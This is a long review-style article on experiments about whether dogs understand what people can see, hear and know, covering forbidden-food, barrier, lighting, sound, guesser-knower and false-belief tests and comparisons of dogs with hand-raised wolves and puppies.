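The dogs' response to a turned back depended on the task. When a helper sent them with an object to an owner sitting in a chair, they usually went round to the front, but they rarely did so in a game of fetch. The researchers suggest that owners pick up a ball wherever the dog drops it, so dogs have no reason to bring it round. A dog could understand that its owner can't see the ball and still not bother, but dogs that had learned a separate habit for each task would also behave this way.

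Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2011) found in *Can your dog read your mind?* that dogs respond more to some visual signs of attention than to others, and that wolves respond to human attention under some conditions.

In another experiment by members of the Hungarian team, dogs were more likely to obey a command when the speaker faced an empty space than when the speaker faced another person. The speaker wasn't facing the dog in either case, so this result is harder to explain by a simple rule about people who face the dog. Dogs may understand whom a command is for, or they may have learned that people who are looking at each other usually aren't talking to a dog.

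### Puppy-dog eyes

Dogs' faces also move more when a person is facing them. In *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* (2017), Kaminski, Hynds and colleagues tied each of 24 dogs to a one-metre lead in front of a woman who stood still for two minutes. She either faced the dog or turned her back, and either held out food or showed empty hands. A trained coder recorded the dogs' facial movements from video.

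The dogs raised their inner eyebrows about twice as often when the woman faced them, with a mean rate of 0.121 compared with 0.056. This movement makes a dog's eyes look larger, an expression people call puppy-dog eyes. The dogs also showed their tongues somewhat more and made more sounds. The food had no significant effect on their faces, although the researchers had expected it to excite the dogs. They therefore suggested that facial expressions do more than reveal excitement, and that dogs may use them to communicate.

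The researchers were cautious about this interpretation. Nearly all the facial movements they measured became more frequent when the woman faced the dog, so it was unclear whether the dogs were choosing a particular expression. Seeing a human face might also excite a dog in a way that food doesn't, and the researchers did not measure the dogs' physiological arousal.

Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, found a simpler explanation for why dogs raise their eyebrows, which is that the eyebrows move with the eyes. They trained 21 dogs, nearly all Labradors, to wait at a window for food or a toy, delivered either by a friendly woman sitting behind it or by a machine. The dogs raised their eyebrows more in front of the machine, the opposite of what would be expected if they did it to communicate. Only 6% of the eyebrow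 movements occurred without an eye movement.

The dogs in the 2017 experiment may therefore have raised their eyebrows because they moved their eyes more when they had a face to look at. Bremhorst and colleagues did not test this directly. They compared a person with a machine, not a face with a turned back. They also always tested the dogs with the machine first, so the order could explain some of the difference. But their results make the eyebrow movements poor evidence that dogs know when a person can see their faces.

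### Barriers that block the person's view

In all these experiments, the person looked different when she was paying attention. In their 2023 review, also called *Canine perspective taking*, Ludwig Huber and Lucrezia Lonardo argue that a better test would keep the person's behaviour the same and change only what she can perceive, which barriers make possible.

In *Visual perspective taking in dogs (Canis familiaris) in the presence of barriers* (Bräuer, Call and Tomasello, 2004), a person again forbade dogs to take food. Huber and Lonardo estimate from the published graphs that ten dogs ate the food in about 80% of trials when a barrier hid it from the person, and in 56% when the barrier didn't hide it. The barrier's presence alone therefore can't explain the difference.

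The dogs might still have felt safer with something solid between them and the person. A second experiment, with 17 dogs, tested this by using three barriers:

| Barrier | What the person could see | Trials in which dogs ate the food |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Neither the approach nor the theft | 76% |
| Large, with a window | The theft but not the approach | 69% |
| Small | The approach but not the theft | 63% |

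The small barrier offers less protection as well as less concealment, so it can't show which of the two mattered to the dogs. The two large barriers make a better comparison, but the difference between them was only seven percentage points, or about half a trial per dog, since each dog had eight trials with each barrier. Seeing the person's eyes through the window might have put the dogs off, but they didn't hesitate more when they reached the window than they did with the small barrier.

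A later experiment gave 171 dogs a choice between two pieces of forbidden food, one behind a transparent barrier and one behind an opaque barrier that hid it from their owner. About 64% took the hidden piece first. The preference is modest, but the sample is far larger than in most of the experiments on jays, ravens or dogs.

Dogs also seem to consider what a barrier hides from a person when they are cooperating with her. In a 2009 experiment with 47 dogs, a person told each dog to fetch while one toy lay behind a transparent barrier and another behind an opaque one. The dogs chose the toy behind the transparent barrier in about 73% of trials when it was the only one she could see, and in 52% when she could see both. But they also chose it in about 62% of trials when she could see neither, so part of their preference may have been unrelated to what she could see.

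In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) account for body orientation but not visual barriers* (2014), MacLean and colleagues found that dogs followed pointing somewhat more often when the person faced them (62%) than when her back was turned (55%). But when she pointed vaguely towards two containers, the dogs chose the one behind a transparent barrier about as often when she could see only that container (48%) as when she could see both (49%). Huber and Lonardo suggest that the gesture was too vague. The person had also put food in both containers, so the dogs had reason to think she knew about both.

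### What the dog itself can see

Dogs may pass the barrier tests by relying on what they themselves can see. A dog that has seen a person through a transparent barrier might avoid food near that barrier without considering what the person can see. Psychologists call this an egocentric strategy. Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is dogs’ tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced by humans’ auditory perspective?* that this strategy could explain much of the earlier evidence about what dogs know of human perception.

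*Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others* (Bräuer, Keckeisen and colleagues, 2013) tested this with dogs that could not see the person while stealing. The dogs could reach forbidden food through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. When the person had stayed nearby, 52% chose the opaque tunnel, compared with 43% when she had left and 40% when she had encouraged them to take the food. All three figures are close to chance.

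The researchers concluded that dogs judge what a person can see by what they themselves can see. Huber and Lonardo suggest instead that the dogs may not have been able to tell which tunnel was transparent, because both were entirely inside the apparatus. If so, the result is weak evidence of how dogs judge what a person can see.

### Stealing in the dark

Changing the lighting separates what the dog sees of the person from what the person sees of the food. In 2013 Juliane Kaminski, who had also worked on the first forbidden-food experiment, and two colleagues used one lamp to light the person and another to light the food. The 28 dogs stole the food in these shares of trials:

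| | Person in the dark | Person in the light |
|---|---|---|
| Food in the dark | 83% | 66% |
| Food in the light | 60% | 41% |

The dogs also waited longer before taking food that was lit, whether or not the person was lit. But 12 dogs tested with the person out of the room took lit food faster than food in the dark, so the delay wasn't just wariness of lit food. Kaminski's team concluded that dogs may consider whether the person can see the food.

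The percentages only partly support this. Lighting the food reduced stealing by 23 to 25 points, as we would expect if dogs considered the person's view. But lighting the person also reduced it by 17 to 19 points, even though this doesn't help the person see food in the dark. The dogs may have stolen less because they could see the person watching them, or because they became more cautious as the room got brighter, as a third experiment also suggested. The delay before stealing is better evidence of perspective taking than the amount stolen, because it depended on whether the food was lit and not on whether the person was.

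Dogs could also have learned at home that taking food in a bright place gets them into trouble when somebody is around. That would explain why they hesitated over lit food only when the person was present, although few dogs have probably met people who sit in the dark beside lit food often enough to learn from it.

### Silent and noisy thefts

Experiments with sound give clearer results. Kundey, De Los Reyes and colleagues (2010), in *Domesticated dogs (Canis familiaris) react to what others can and cannot hear*, hung small bells across the openings of two containers and removed the ringers from one set. A person first told the dog not to take a treat from a plate. She then put a treat in each container, showing the dog which one jingled, and sat between the containers. She either looked straight ahead or put her head between her knees.

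When the person looked ahead, four of ten pet dogs went to the silent container, compared with ten of ten when her head was down. Among shelter dogs, the numbers were four of ten and nine of ten. Kundey and colleagues reported both differences as significant. An exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives p-values of about 0.01 for the pet dogs and 0.06 for the shelter dogs. With the two groups combined, a difference this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

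Like the scrub jays with their pebbles and soil, the dogs favoured the quiet option only when they could be heard but not seen, so they had no general preference for silence. Kundey and colleagues argue that behaviour reading can't easily explain this, because dogs rarely come across jingle bells and had not learned how people react to them. But the dogs could have learned from other noises that sound makes people look up, since most dogs have probably rattled a bin or knocked something over.

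It is also unclear whether the dogs thought they were stealing. The person had forbidden them to take the treat on the plate but hadn't repeated the command for the containers. All 40 dogs, including the 20 she could see, went to a container within 30 seconds. Seeing a person curled up with her head between her knees might also make a dog slightly nervous, and that alone could lead it to avoid jingling bells.

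In the second part of a 2013 experiment by Bräuer and colleagues, dogs could approach forbidden food across a noisy mat or a silent one. When the person had stayed nearby, 87% chose the silent side, compared with 53% when she had left and 44% when she had encouraged them. A dislike of noise would have produced the same preference in all three conditions. The dogs also couldn't see her while they stole the food, so they weren't responding to her posture at that moment.

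Dogs may do better with sound than with sight because a dog hears roughly what a person nearby hears. A dog can tell that a mat is noisy by listening to its own steps, but it can't see how visible its body is from the other side of a tunnel. An egocentric strategy, in which the dog uses its own perception as a guide to the person's, therefore works well for sound but often fails for sight. Bräuer concludes in her thesis, *Perspectives on Dog–Human Interactions* (2021), that dogs use certain strategies to judge what people can perceive.

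### Where learned postures fall short

The evidence is better for some cues than for others. In the table, they run from the best supported to the least, with a judgement of whether dogs could simply have learned which postures come before being stopped:

| Cue | Evidence that dogs respond to it | Do learned postures explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Strong, in several forbidden-food experiments | Yes |
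| Body | Strong, across stealing, obeying and following pointing | Yes |
| Head | Good, especially from begging | Yes, if dogs also learn who gives them food |
| Eyes | Moderate, from closed eyes and blindfolds | Yes, with the same addition |
| Sound | Moderate, with large effects but one trial per dog | Poorly |
| Barriers | Mixed, with modest effects and some failures | Poorly |
| Light | Limited, with measures that partly disagree | Only the effect of lighting the person |

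Sound ranks above barriers because two separate teams found large effects for sound, whereas dogs ignored barriers in some of the pointing tests and did not choose the opaque tunnel. Facial expressions are not in the table because dogs make them in response to a person's body and face, and learned postures or excitement could explain them.

Dogs prefer hidden food even when the person's posture stays the same, delay taking lit food, and approach food quietly when the person is out of sight. Learning which postures are dangerous explains these results poorly. If dogs learned to act this way, they must have learned other things too. They might have learned that food near a barrier is risky if they can see a person through it, that lit food is risky when somebody is in the room, and that noise brings people back. A dog could have learned all of this from years in a family's kitchen.

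If dogs learn from separate lessons, each lesson adds a rule, so by Whiten's count of links a single state such as "she can tell what I'm doing" would be simpler. But a dog with such a state should have used barriers more consistently. Dogs' uneven performance fits separate lessons better, although some of the failures may be due to confusing tasks.

Later experiments tried to rule out the possibility that dogs rely on what they themselves can see, with conflicting results. Dogs failed the experience-projection test by Lonardo and colleagues, but in the 2025 experiment *Canine perspective taking*, dogs alone in a room stole food from the place hidden from a person they could not see.

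## Whether dogs know what a person has seen

A dog that waits for a person to turn away before stealing food only needs to respond to what the person can see at that moment. Researchers have also tested whether dogs act on what a person saw earlier.

*Domestic dogs are sensitive to a human's perspective* (Kaminski, Bräuer and colleagues, 2009) reports the fetching experiment in which dogs tended to bring the toy that the person could see. In a second test, both toys were behind opaque barriers. The person watched one toy being placed, then left the room, so only the dog saw the other being placed. When she returned and told the dog to fetch, dogs were about equally likely to bring either toy.

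A dog that understood what the person knew should have brought the toy she had seen. Huber (2026) asks in *Popperian Dogs* why a dog would think about this when any toy would satisfy the command. The question is fair, but in the test where the person could see only one of the toys, any toy would also have satisfied her, and the dogs still showed a preference.

In other experiments, dogs were more likely to show a helper where a toy was hidden if the helper had not seen someone hide it. Huber points out that the dogs may just have been more excited when their owners reappeared.

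### Choosing whom to follow

Dogs have done better when choosing between two people. In the guesser-knower task, which Daniel Povinelli and two colleagues devised for chimpanzees in 1990, one person sees where food is hidden and another doesn't. Each then points to a different container, and the animal chooses which to search.

Maginnity and Grace tried this with dogs in 2014. One person, the guesser, left the room while the other, the knower, put food in one of four containers. According to the Psychonomic Society's *#caninecog*, 13 of 16 dogs followed the knower's pointing on the first trial. The dogs might have preferred whoever had handled the food, so in two further versions a third person hid it. In one, the guesser covered her eyes with her hands while the knower covered her cheeks. In the other, the guesser looked at the ceiling. The dogs still preferred the knower.

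*Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following in a Guesser–Knower task* (Catala, Mang and colleagues, 2017) repeated the version in which the guesser leaves, using 16 new dogs. The dogs chose the knower's container in 72% of trials, almost the same as the 73% in the original. When both people had watched the hiding, the dogs followed the one who had handled the food in 56% of trials, which is not significantly above chance (p = 0.064). However, a slight preference for that person may have contributed to the 72%.

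In all these versions, the guesser visibly behaved differently from the knower by leaving, covering her eyes or looking up. A dog could learn to ignore people who do these things without having any idea what they know. Catala and colleagues therefore added a test in which both informants looked in the same direction.

A man knelt behind a low screen with one woman on each side of him. Both women looked down and to the same side while he put food in one of the containers. If both looked to the dog's left, the woman on the right could see the man, while the woman on the left, the guesser, was looking away from him. The screen hid the containers from the dog, so it couldn't follow anyone's gaze to the food. The women regularly swapped roles. Both always knew where the food was, so the guesser had no reason to point less confidently.

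The dogs followed the knower in 62% of trials, or about 15 out of 24, compared with the 12 expected by chance. Only three dogs had a significant preference individually, but the group's preference remained significant without them. On the first trial, 13 of the 16 dogs chose the knower, and the dogs did not improve with practice. They had therefore not learned the preference during the test.

This clever control doesn't remove every visible difference. The women held their heads in the same position relative to the room, but one was turned towards the man and the other away from him. Catala and colleagues accept that dogs may have learned at home that people looking towards something are better guides than people looking away, and may have applied this to the hidden food.

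In his 2026 review, Huber, who took part in the experiment, also suggests that the knower may sometimes have moved her head and eyes to follow the hiding, while the guesser stayed still. According to the original article, the knower kept looking straight to the side and did not follow the man's hands. When Huber's team repeated the test with more dogs and had both women stare at the wall, the dogs no longer preferred the knower. They did prefer her when the guesser turned her back, so they could still do the task when one person was obviously inattentive.

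The repeat was still under review in March 2026. If it holds up, it removes the strongest evidence that dogs use an informant's position in the room to work out what she has seen. Huber adds that dogs retested in the same year behaved inconsistently, and that small changes in procedure seemed to matter a great deal. The task may therefore be a poor measure of any individual dog's ability.

### Advice from someone who is mistaken

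In 2021 Lonardo, Huber and two colleagues published a test of false belief with 260 dogs. They had registered their plan publicly before testing, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Each dog watched food go into one bucket and then move to another. A woman then recommended the first bucket, now empty. For some dogs, she had been out of the room during the move, so she should have believed the food was still in the first bucket. For others, she had left at a different time and seen the move.

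Most dogs (61.5%) ignored her and went to the food. In the main comparison, 48% followed her advice when she had not seen the food being moved, compared with 29% when she had. The 2023 review *Canine perspective taking* relied especially on this result when it concluded that dogs might be sensitive to what others "see, know, intend, and believe".

It is hard to say why a dog that understood beliefs would behave like this. The dogs may have thought that the woman who had seen the move was lying and that the other was honestly mistaken. But the dogs had watched the food move themselves, so they had no reason to act on even an honest mistake. The researchers also proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

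The 50 terriers did the opposite of the other dogs and followed the woman more often when she had seen the move. Huber suggests that this may be because people bred terriers to hunt alone. He also points out that the terriers behaved like the infants and apes in similar experiments. But if dogs can show that they understand belief by following the woman either more or less often when she is mistaken, almost any difference could count as success.

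A simpler possibility is that dogs connect a person with the last bucket that held food while she was in the room. If so, they would expect the woman who missed the move to go to the first bucket, and might hesitate when the other woman went there.

In *Is dogs' tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced by humans' auditory perspective?*, Lonardo and colleagues propose another explanation, called altercentric bias, in which another individual's belief can automatically influence a dog's choice, even when the belief is no use to the dog. A dog that knows the food has moved may still be drawn to the first bucket because the woman thinks the food is there. Chimpanzees have shown a similar bias, searching closer to where a person wrongly believed food to be. The bias would explain why dogs follow a mistaken person, but not why terriers didn't.

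To test this explanation, the researchers removed the visible difference between the two women. The woman now crouched facing the wall, so she could only learn where the food was by listening. Each bucket's lid had ten bells. In practice trials, she listened to the food being hidden and then always recommended the right bucket, which gave the dogs a chance to learn that she could hear where the food went.

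In the test, 80 dogs saw someone noisily move the food to the other bucket. Another 80 saw the food moved silently. The person moving it took off her shoes, handled the first lid carefully and used padding and bells without clappers at the second bucket, so the woman at the wall would have believed that the food was still in the first bucket. A third group of 80 saw the same silent move, but the woman turned round and watched. This group was included to check whether the silence itself affected the dogs.

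Half of the dogs followed the woman's advice when she could neither see nor hear the move, compared with 39% when she heard it and 38% when she watched it. Altercentric bias predicts this pattern, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.22). The researchers had chosen the number of dogs to detect a difference of about 19 percentage points, like the one found in 2021. They estimate that they would need about 420 dogs to detect a difference as small as the one they found.

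Lonardo and colleagues also combined these results with those from 2021 and found a significant difference between the mistaken woman and the one who learned of the move in the same way (p = 0.044). This is weaker support than it appears, because the combined data include the larger 2021 difference, which was the finding that needed confirmation.

Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different models predict the data, favoured the model with no difference between the conditions. They describe this evidence as extremely weak, but the reported value is 1.73 on a log scale. If that is a natural logarithm, the data were more than five times as likely under the model with no difference. A small effect is still possible, but this is a reason not to treat the result as almost showing one.

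The dogs may also have thought that a woman who crouched motionless against a wall wasn't listening. People often hear things without reacting, but dogs may not know this.

### Looking through a tunnel

The goggles test avoids visible differences, because the dog's only clue to what the person can see is its own earlier experience. Lonardo and colleagues ran two versions in 2024, using a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel that otherwise looked the same. A transparent screen blocked one tunnel and an opaque screen blocked the other. The dogs first saw the screens from the side of the room where the person would later be. From their own starting position, they could see the tunnels but not the screens inside.

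The researchers checked that the dogs remembered which tunnel they could see through. A woman sat out of sight behind the tunnels and began chopping on a board, which gave the dogs a reason to try to see her. Of the 32 dogs in the first experiment, 23 went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen. The researchers excluded five more dogs that never looked through it in two attempts.

In the main part of this experiment, a bucket stood at the dog's end of each tunnel. The woman knelt in view at the other side of the room, looked back and forth between the dog and one tunnel, and then stared into that tunnel for ten seconds. She couldn't see the bucket through the opaque screen. A dog that applied its own experience to her should have followed her gaze more when the screen was transparent.

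The dogs looked first to the side she was looking at in 60% of trials, significantly more than chance. But which screen was in the tunnel had no significant effect on where they looked (p = 0.715). Its effect on which bucket they approached first was closer to significance (p = 0.073). A further test examined whether the dogs divided their looking time the same way in both conditions. It ruled out a difference of 25 percentage points, but a smaller difference could still be real and important.

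This version is weak because the woman had put both buckets in place, so she knew what was behind the opaque screen and might have been looking towards it for that reason. A dog that understood this would have followed her gaze in either case.

The second experiment, with 60 other dogs, used forbidden food, a setting in which chimpanzees had passed such tests. A plate of food lay at the dog's end of each tunnel. The woman told the dog not to take it, then either hid behind a curtain between the tunnels or left the room. From behind the curtain, she could see the plate at the end of the transparent tunnel. A dog that realised this should have gone to the other plate first.

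The dogs showed no such preference. They took the food behind the opaque screen first slightly less than half the time, whether she was behind the curtain or had left. They took longer to steal anything when she was still in the room, so they had not forgotten her.

The dogs may have had little reason to choose carefully, because they usually ate both pieces of food and nothing happened if they took the one she could see. The curtain may also have made her seem less able to stop them. But the researchers had chosen dogs that were neither very obedient nor very disobedient, from breeds that an earlier study had found more likely to take their owner's view into account. The dogs were no more careful on their first trial, before they could have learned that stealing had no consequences.

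Lonardo and colleagues mention one other goggles test with dogs, a 2024 preprint by West-Brownbill and three colleagues. It used a different apparatus and also found that dogs did not choose the side where the person couldn't see them.

### A person the dog can only hear

*Canine perspective taking*, a 2025 experiment by Huber and four colleagues, gave a more positive result. They based it on the experiment with ravens and a peephole. A dog first explored a room while a woman chopped carrots behind a partition. The dog could see her through a gap in the curtains from one feeding place but not from another. She later put sausage on a plate at each place, told the dog to leave it alone, and took both plates away if the dog approached.

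In the final test, nobody was behind the partition. A loudspeaker played either the sound of chopping or street noise, and the dog was free to take the sausage. Of the 36 dogs that heard chopping, 28 went first to the plate from which they had been unable to see the woman, compared with 20 of the 37 that heard street noise, a significant difference (p = 0.028).

The dogs preferred the plate nearer the sound, so they were not simply avoiding it. They might have been attracted to the sound if chopping at home had often meant food. The researchers consider this unlikely, because most dogs eat food that needs no chopping, and because a dog attracted by the sound should have gone to the gap to see what was making it. They suggest testing this by playing the sound to dogs that have never explored the room.

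The result shows that dogs can combine a sound with something they saw once, but not that they think about what the woman can see. A dog could avoid the plate because the woman would be able to see the dog there, or because the dog had seen her from that spot, which is the egocentric strategy again. The 2025 article states that the data can't distinguish these explanations. In his 2026 review, Huber leans towards the first because of earlier experiments with barriers, darkness and toys. But those results were modest or open to other explanations, so they can't settle the question.

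The egocentric strategy of only avoiding places where they have seen a particular person would also help to explain why dogs passed this test but not the one with forbidden food and tunnels. In the carrot experiment, the dogs had seen the woman from the plate they later avoided. Before the tunnel experiment, their owner had shown them food and a ball at the screens, so the tunnels may not have reminded them of the woman who had forbidden them to eat.

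### Three cups and a human rival

Most of these experiments tested whether dogs responded to what a person could see or had seen when they were obeying her or taking her advice. In *Do dogs know what humans know?*, Noordenbos, Beerda and colleagues (2025) instead had dogs compete with a person in a game that chimpanzees had succeeded at in 2008.

The dog and an unfamiliar woman sat facing each other, with three cups on a board between them. An experimenter put food under two cups and showed the dog that the third was empty. A curtain blocked the woman's view for part of this, so she saw only one cup being filled. The dog and the woman then took turns choosing a cup until the food was gone, and neither could see the other's first choice.

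When the woman chose first, she took the food she had seen hidden. The dog should then have chosen the other full cup. When the dog chose first, both cups still held food, so it had no immediate reason to prefer either.

In two further kinds of trial, the woman saw everything or nothing. When she saw everything, the dog could also watch her choose. When she saw nothing, the dog had no way to work out which cup she had chosen, so any preference would suggest that it was picking up some unintended cue. The dogs chose as follows when she went first:

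| What the woman saw | Full cup she left | Cup she had emptied | Cup that was always empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup being filled | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Everything, and the dog saw her choose | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Nothing | 52% | 26% | 23% |

The difference between 44% and 37% was not significant (p = 0.323). The researchers note that 44% is above the 33% expected from choosing among three cups at random, but the dogs knew that one cup was empty and mostly avoided it, which raises the figure for both of the others. If we leave out choices of the empty cup, which is a fairer measure, the order of turns made almost no difference. The dogs chose the cup that only they had seen being filled 54% of the time when the woman went first and 53% when they went first.

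The published averages for trials in which the dog went first add up to only 95%, apparently because one dog that missed a day of testing was counted as zero. This doesn't affect the 53%, because it lowers the figures for both cups by the same proportion.

The other trials show how hard the game was. Even when the dogs had watched the woman take the food from a cup, they still chose that cup 30% of the time. By the same measure as before, they picked the right cup 62% of the time, and dogs that had to infer her choice were unlikely to do better. The largest rise to be expected was therefore from 53% to 62%, and the experiment had only 22 dogs with which to detect it.

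The trials in which she saw nothing are more worrying. The dogs should have been equally likely to choose either cup that had held food, but they chose the one she had left twice as often as the one she had emptied. Noordenbos and colleagues report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.153) and conclude that the dogs made little use of unintended cues. Yet it is larger than the difference in trials where the dogs saw her choose. Some dogs may have heard which cup the experimenter lifted, or noticed the woman glance at it when the curtain opened. If so, the same cues could have helped them in the main trials, and even the small preference there may not reflect what she knew.

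Of the 42 dogs that started training, only 24 passed, and two of those dropped out for other reasons before the test. Most of the dogs that failed at the last stage had begun to choose the same position every time. Some always went to the cup the woman had just chosen, perhaps because dogs are attracted to things that people handle or point to. The dogs that passed were probably unusually keen on food and willing to cooperate.

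The chimpanzees in the 2008 experiment were more likely to choose the cup that only they had seen being filled if they chose after their rival than if they chose first. The dogs were not, but they were playing against a person, while the chimpanzees were playing against other chimpanzees. When children and adults went first, they took the food that both players knew about, which left the other piece for their next turn. Neither the chimpanzees nor the dogs did this.

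### Missing ability or unsuitable tests

Noordenbos and colleagues suggest that the dogs may not have seen the woman as a rival. In an experiment where animals had to pull a string with a person, wolves tended to take the lead, while dogs more often waited for the person to start. If people bred dogs to defer to humans, a dog might not compete with the woman for a cup even if it knew that she was unaware of the food under it. The researchers propose having two dogs play against each other, since pet dogs guard food and toys from other dogs.

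Deference could explain the result with the cups, but it can't be the main reason dogs have failed so many different tests. Dogs weren't competing with anyone in the game of fetch or when they chose between two people pointing. They also readily take forbidden food once a person stops watching, so they are willing to act against a person's wishes when they benefit.

A more general problem is that the tasks were demanding. Dogs had to keep track of curtains, lids, tunnels and people changing places, often in a single session. Dogs can remember where an object is hidden for at least four minutes, so forgetting is probably not the difficulty, but a dog might remember each event and still fail to put them together. When choosing a cup, it had to recall what the woman had seen, infer which cup she would have picked and realise that this cup was now empty. Chimpanzees managed this, but the game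 may not suit dogs as well.

Noordenbos and colleagues notice that dogs tend to succeed when the knowledgeable person stays in the room with her eyes on the hiding place, and fail when she leaves or a curtain interrupts her view. They suggest that the interruptions make the task harder. We would expect the same pattern if dogs follow whoever looks attentive and don't consider what that person knows.

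The results also get weaker as researchers remove visible differences between people. Dogs followed the knower in 72% of trials when the guesser left the room, and in 62% when both women looked in the same direction. They showed no reliable preference when Huber's team controlled the women's looking behaviour more strictly. The effect of a mistaken belief fell from 19 percentage points to 11 when the woman faced the wall in both conditions. These comparisons are all uncertain, and the tests with fewer cues may also have been harder. Still, the pattern suggests that the dogs relied on visible behaviour, because dogs that understood what each person knew should have done better when the behaviour was the same.

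At present it seems more likely that dogs can't attribute knowledge, or can do so only weakly, than that every test has missed the ability. The positive results all have simpler explanations, and the failures include both cooperative and competitive tasks. This doesn't prove that dogs lack the ability, because several of the tests could easily have missed a small effect and dogs differ a good deal from one another.

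The evidence that dogs know what a person can see at the moment is better, and Lonardo and colleagues suggest connecting it with their goggles test by repeating the experiment with the screens in plain view. If dogs then stole from behind the opaque screen first, this would show that they understood the task and cared about being seen, but had difficulty applying their own experience to someone else. If they still had no preference, the tunnels and curtain would more likely have caused the failure.

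## Where dogs' skill comes from: puppies, wolves and foxes

Dogs are quick to notice where people look and point, and researchers have proposed three main explanations. One is that the skill evolved during domestication. According to the University of Florida's *Wolves show scientists are barking up the wrong tree* (2008), dogs have lived with people for about 14,000 years, and those that understood people better may have left more puppies. Another is that dogs inherited the skill from wolves, which hunt in groups and must track both their partners and their prey. The third is that each dog learns what people's behaviour usually leads to by growing up among them.

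These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Wolves raised by people | Puppies that have seen little of people | Adult dogs with different lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication | Worse than dogs | Skilled | Much alike |
| Wolf ancestry | As good as dogs | Skilled | Much alike |
| Learning | As good as dogs, given similar experience | Unskilled | Different |

A wolf that does well after years with people therefore fits two of the explanations, as does a puppy that does well at eight weeks. More than one explanation could also be true, because domestication could have changed how easily dogs learn about people.

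Most of the evidence comes from the object-choice task, in which a person hides food in one of two containers and then points at, looks at or touches the container with the food. The task tests whether an animal follows a helpful gesture, which it can do without knowing what the person can see. Ravens made little use of pointing in this task.

### Seven wolves and 32 puppies

In 2002 Brian Hare, Michael Tomasello and two colleagues used this task to compare dogs with chimpanzees and wolves. In the first experiment, a person reached towards the correct container, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine of 11 dogs used these clues reliably, compared with two of 11 chimpanzees.

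The team then compared seven adult dogs with seven adult wolves raised by people. The person tapped the right bowl while looking at it, pointed to it from 10 to 15 cm away while looking at it, or pointed to it while looking at the animal. The dogs found more food than the wolves with all three gestures. All seven dogs passed individually when the person tapped the bowl, five when she pointed and looked at it, and four when she pointed but looked at the dog. No wolf passed individually with any gesture. As a group, the wolves beat chance when the person pointed and looked at the bowl, but not when she tapped it, even though tapping should have been the plainest clue.

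Wolves might do badly at any game with a person, so the team also tested five wolves and five dogs on a task where they watched a person hide food and, after a delay, chose where to look for it. Both species did well and did not differ significantly.

Finally, the team tested 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks. Some lived with families, while others stayed in a kennel with their littermates and saw people for only a few minutes a day. When the person pointed and looked, three of six family puppies and five of six kennel puppies passed individually. Older puppies did no better than younger ones. Hare's team concluded that dogs acquired the skill during domestication. But six puppies in each group are too few to show that living with people makes no difference, and even the kennel puppies saw people every day.

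Later studies have cast doubt on the comparison with chimpanzees. Clark et al. (2019) analysed the procedures in experiments with 2,534 dogs and non-human primates and found that researchers had tested the two groups in systematically different ways. For example, apes usually choose from behind bars, while dogs seldom do. The results therefore can't show that evolutionary history caused the difference in performance. Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, tested chimpanzees on requests that a person made by pointing. The chimpanzees' performance varied a good deal but rivalled that of pet dogs in other studies.

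### Wolves on the right side of the fence

The comparison with wolves had a similar problem. Udell, Spencer and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Socialized Wolves Follow Diverse Human Gestures… And They May Not Be Alone*, point out that the wolves in the 2002 study took the test from behind a fence, while the dogs did not. The wolves may also have had too little early contact with people. Wolves need intensive contact from the second week of life to accept people as companions, whereas in some dog breeds the period for such contact lasts until 16 weeks of age.

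In 2008 Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne tested eight wolves at Wolf Park in Indiana, where staff raise the pups by hand and spend time with them every day. They used a harder gesture than Hare's team, in which the person pointed for a few seconds with her finger more than half a metre from the container, then lowered her arm. Six of the wolves followed the gesture reliably, and as a group they did as well as pet dogs tested indoors. According to Faunalytics' *What Separates Dogs from Wolves?*, most pet dogs failed outdoors, as did most stray dogs indoors. Pet dogs behind a fence also failed.

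If the test conditions can make pet dogs fail, the wolves' failure in 2002 may have had little to do with their species. The Wolf Park wolves show that an animal doesn't have to be domesticated to follow a person's pointing, although they had led unusual lives and a wild wolf would probably do much worse.

Udell and colleagues later tested seven Wolf Park wolves and seven pet dogs on nine gestures new to them, and reported that the wolves could use a wide range of the gestures. They also found that coyotes raised around people could follow a pointing gesture. They argue that dogs had seemed uniquely versatile partly because researchers had tested many more dogs. In the previous decade, researchers had tested only 35 wolves, while a single study of dogs could include 180.

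Researchers in Hungary, who also raised wolves by hand, got more mixed results. At four months, both dog and wolf puppies followed a finger 10 cm from the target, but only the dogs followed one 50 cm away. The wolves could learn to do this too with more experience. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009) noticed that wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with the person holding them. The wolf pups also bit their handlers more, and may well have missed the gesture while doing so. The adult wolves in the same study followed the distant point without training.

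The two groups disagreed about whose wolves made the fairer comparison. Ádám Miklósi and József Topál, from the Hungarian group, objected that the Wolf Park wolves had received extensive clicker training, in which a click signals a reward. Udell's team replied that the training was not extensive by the standards of an average pet dog. They added that the Hungarian wolves had moved to a pack at two months old, where their carers visited once or twice a week, while the dogs went on living in people's homes. The wolves and dogs had therefore been living quite differently for two months when they were tested at four months old.

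### Puppies with and without human company

In 2021 Hannah Salomons, Hare and their colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, all between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had had more contact with people, who had fed them by hand and slept beside them from soon after birth, while the dogs had spent more time with their mothers and littermates. In the object-choice task, 17 of 31 dog puppies individually did better than chance, but none of the 26 wolf puppies did.

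If contact with people were enough to produce the skill, the wolves should have done better. Their result is the strongest evidence that dogs start out different from wolves, but it doesn't show that the two differ in how they understand gestures. Wynne suggests in Science News for Students' *Even raised by people, wolves don’t tune into you like your dog* that dogs explore objects near people more because they are happier getting close to a person. The researchers worked only with wolves that were willing to approach people, but those wolves may still have been less eager than the dogs.

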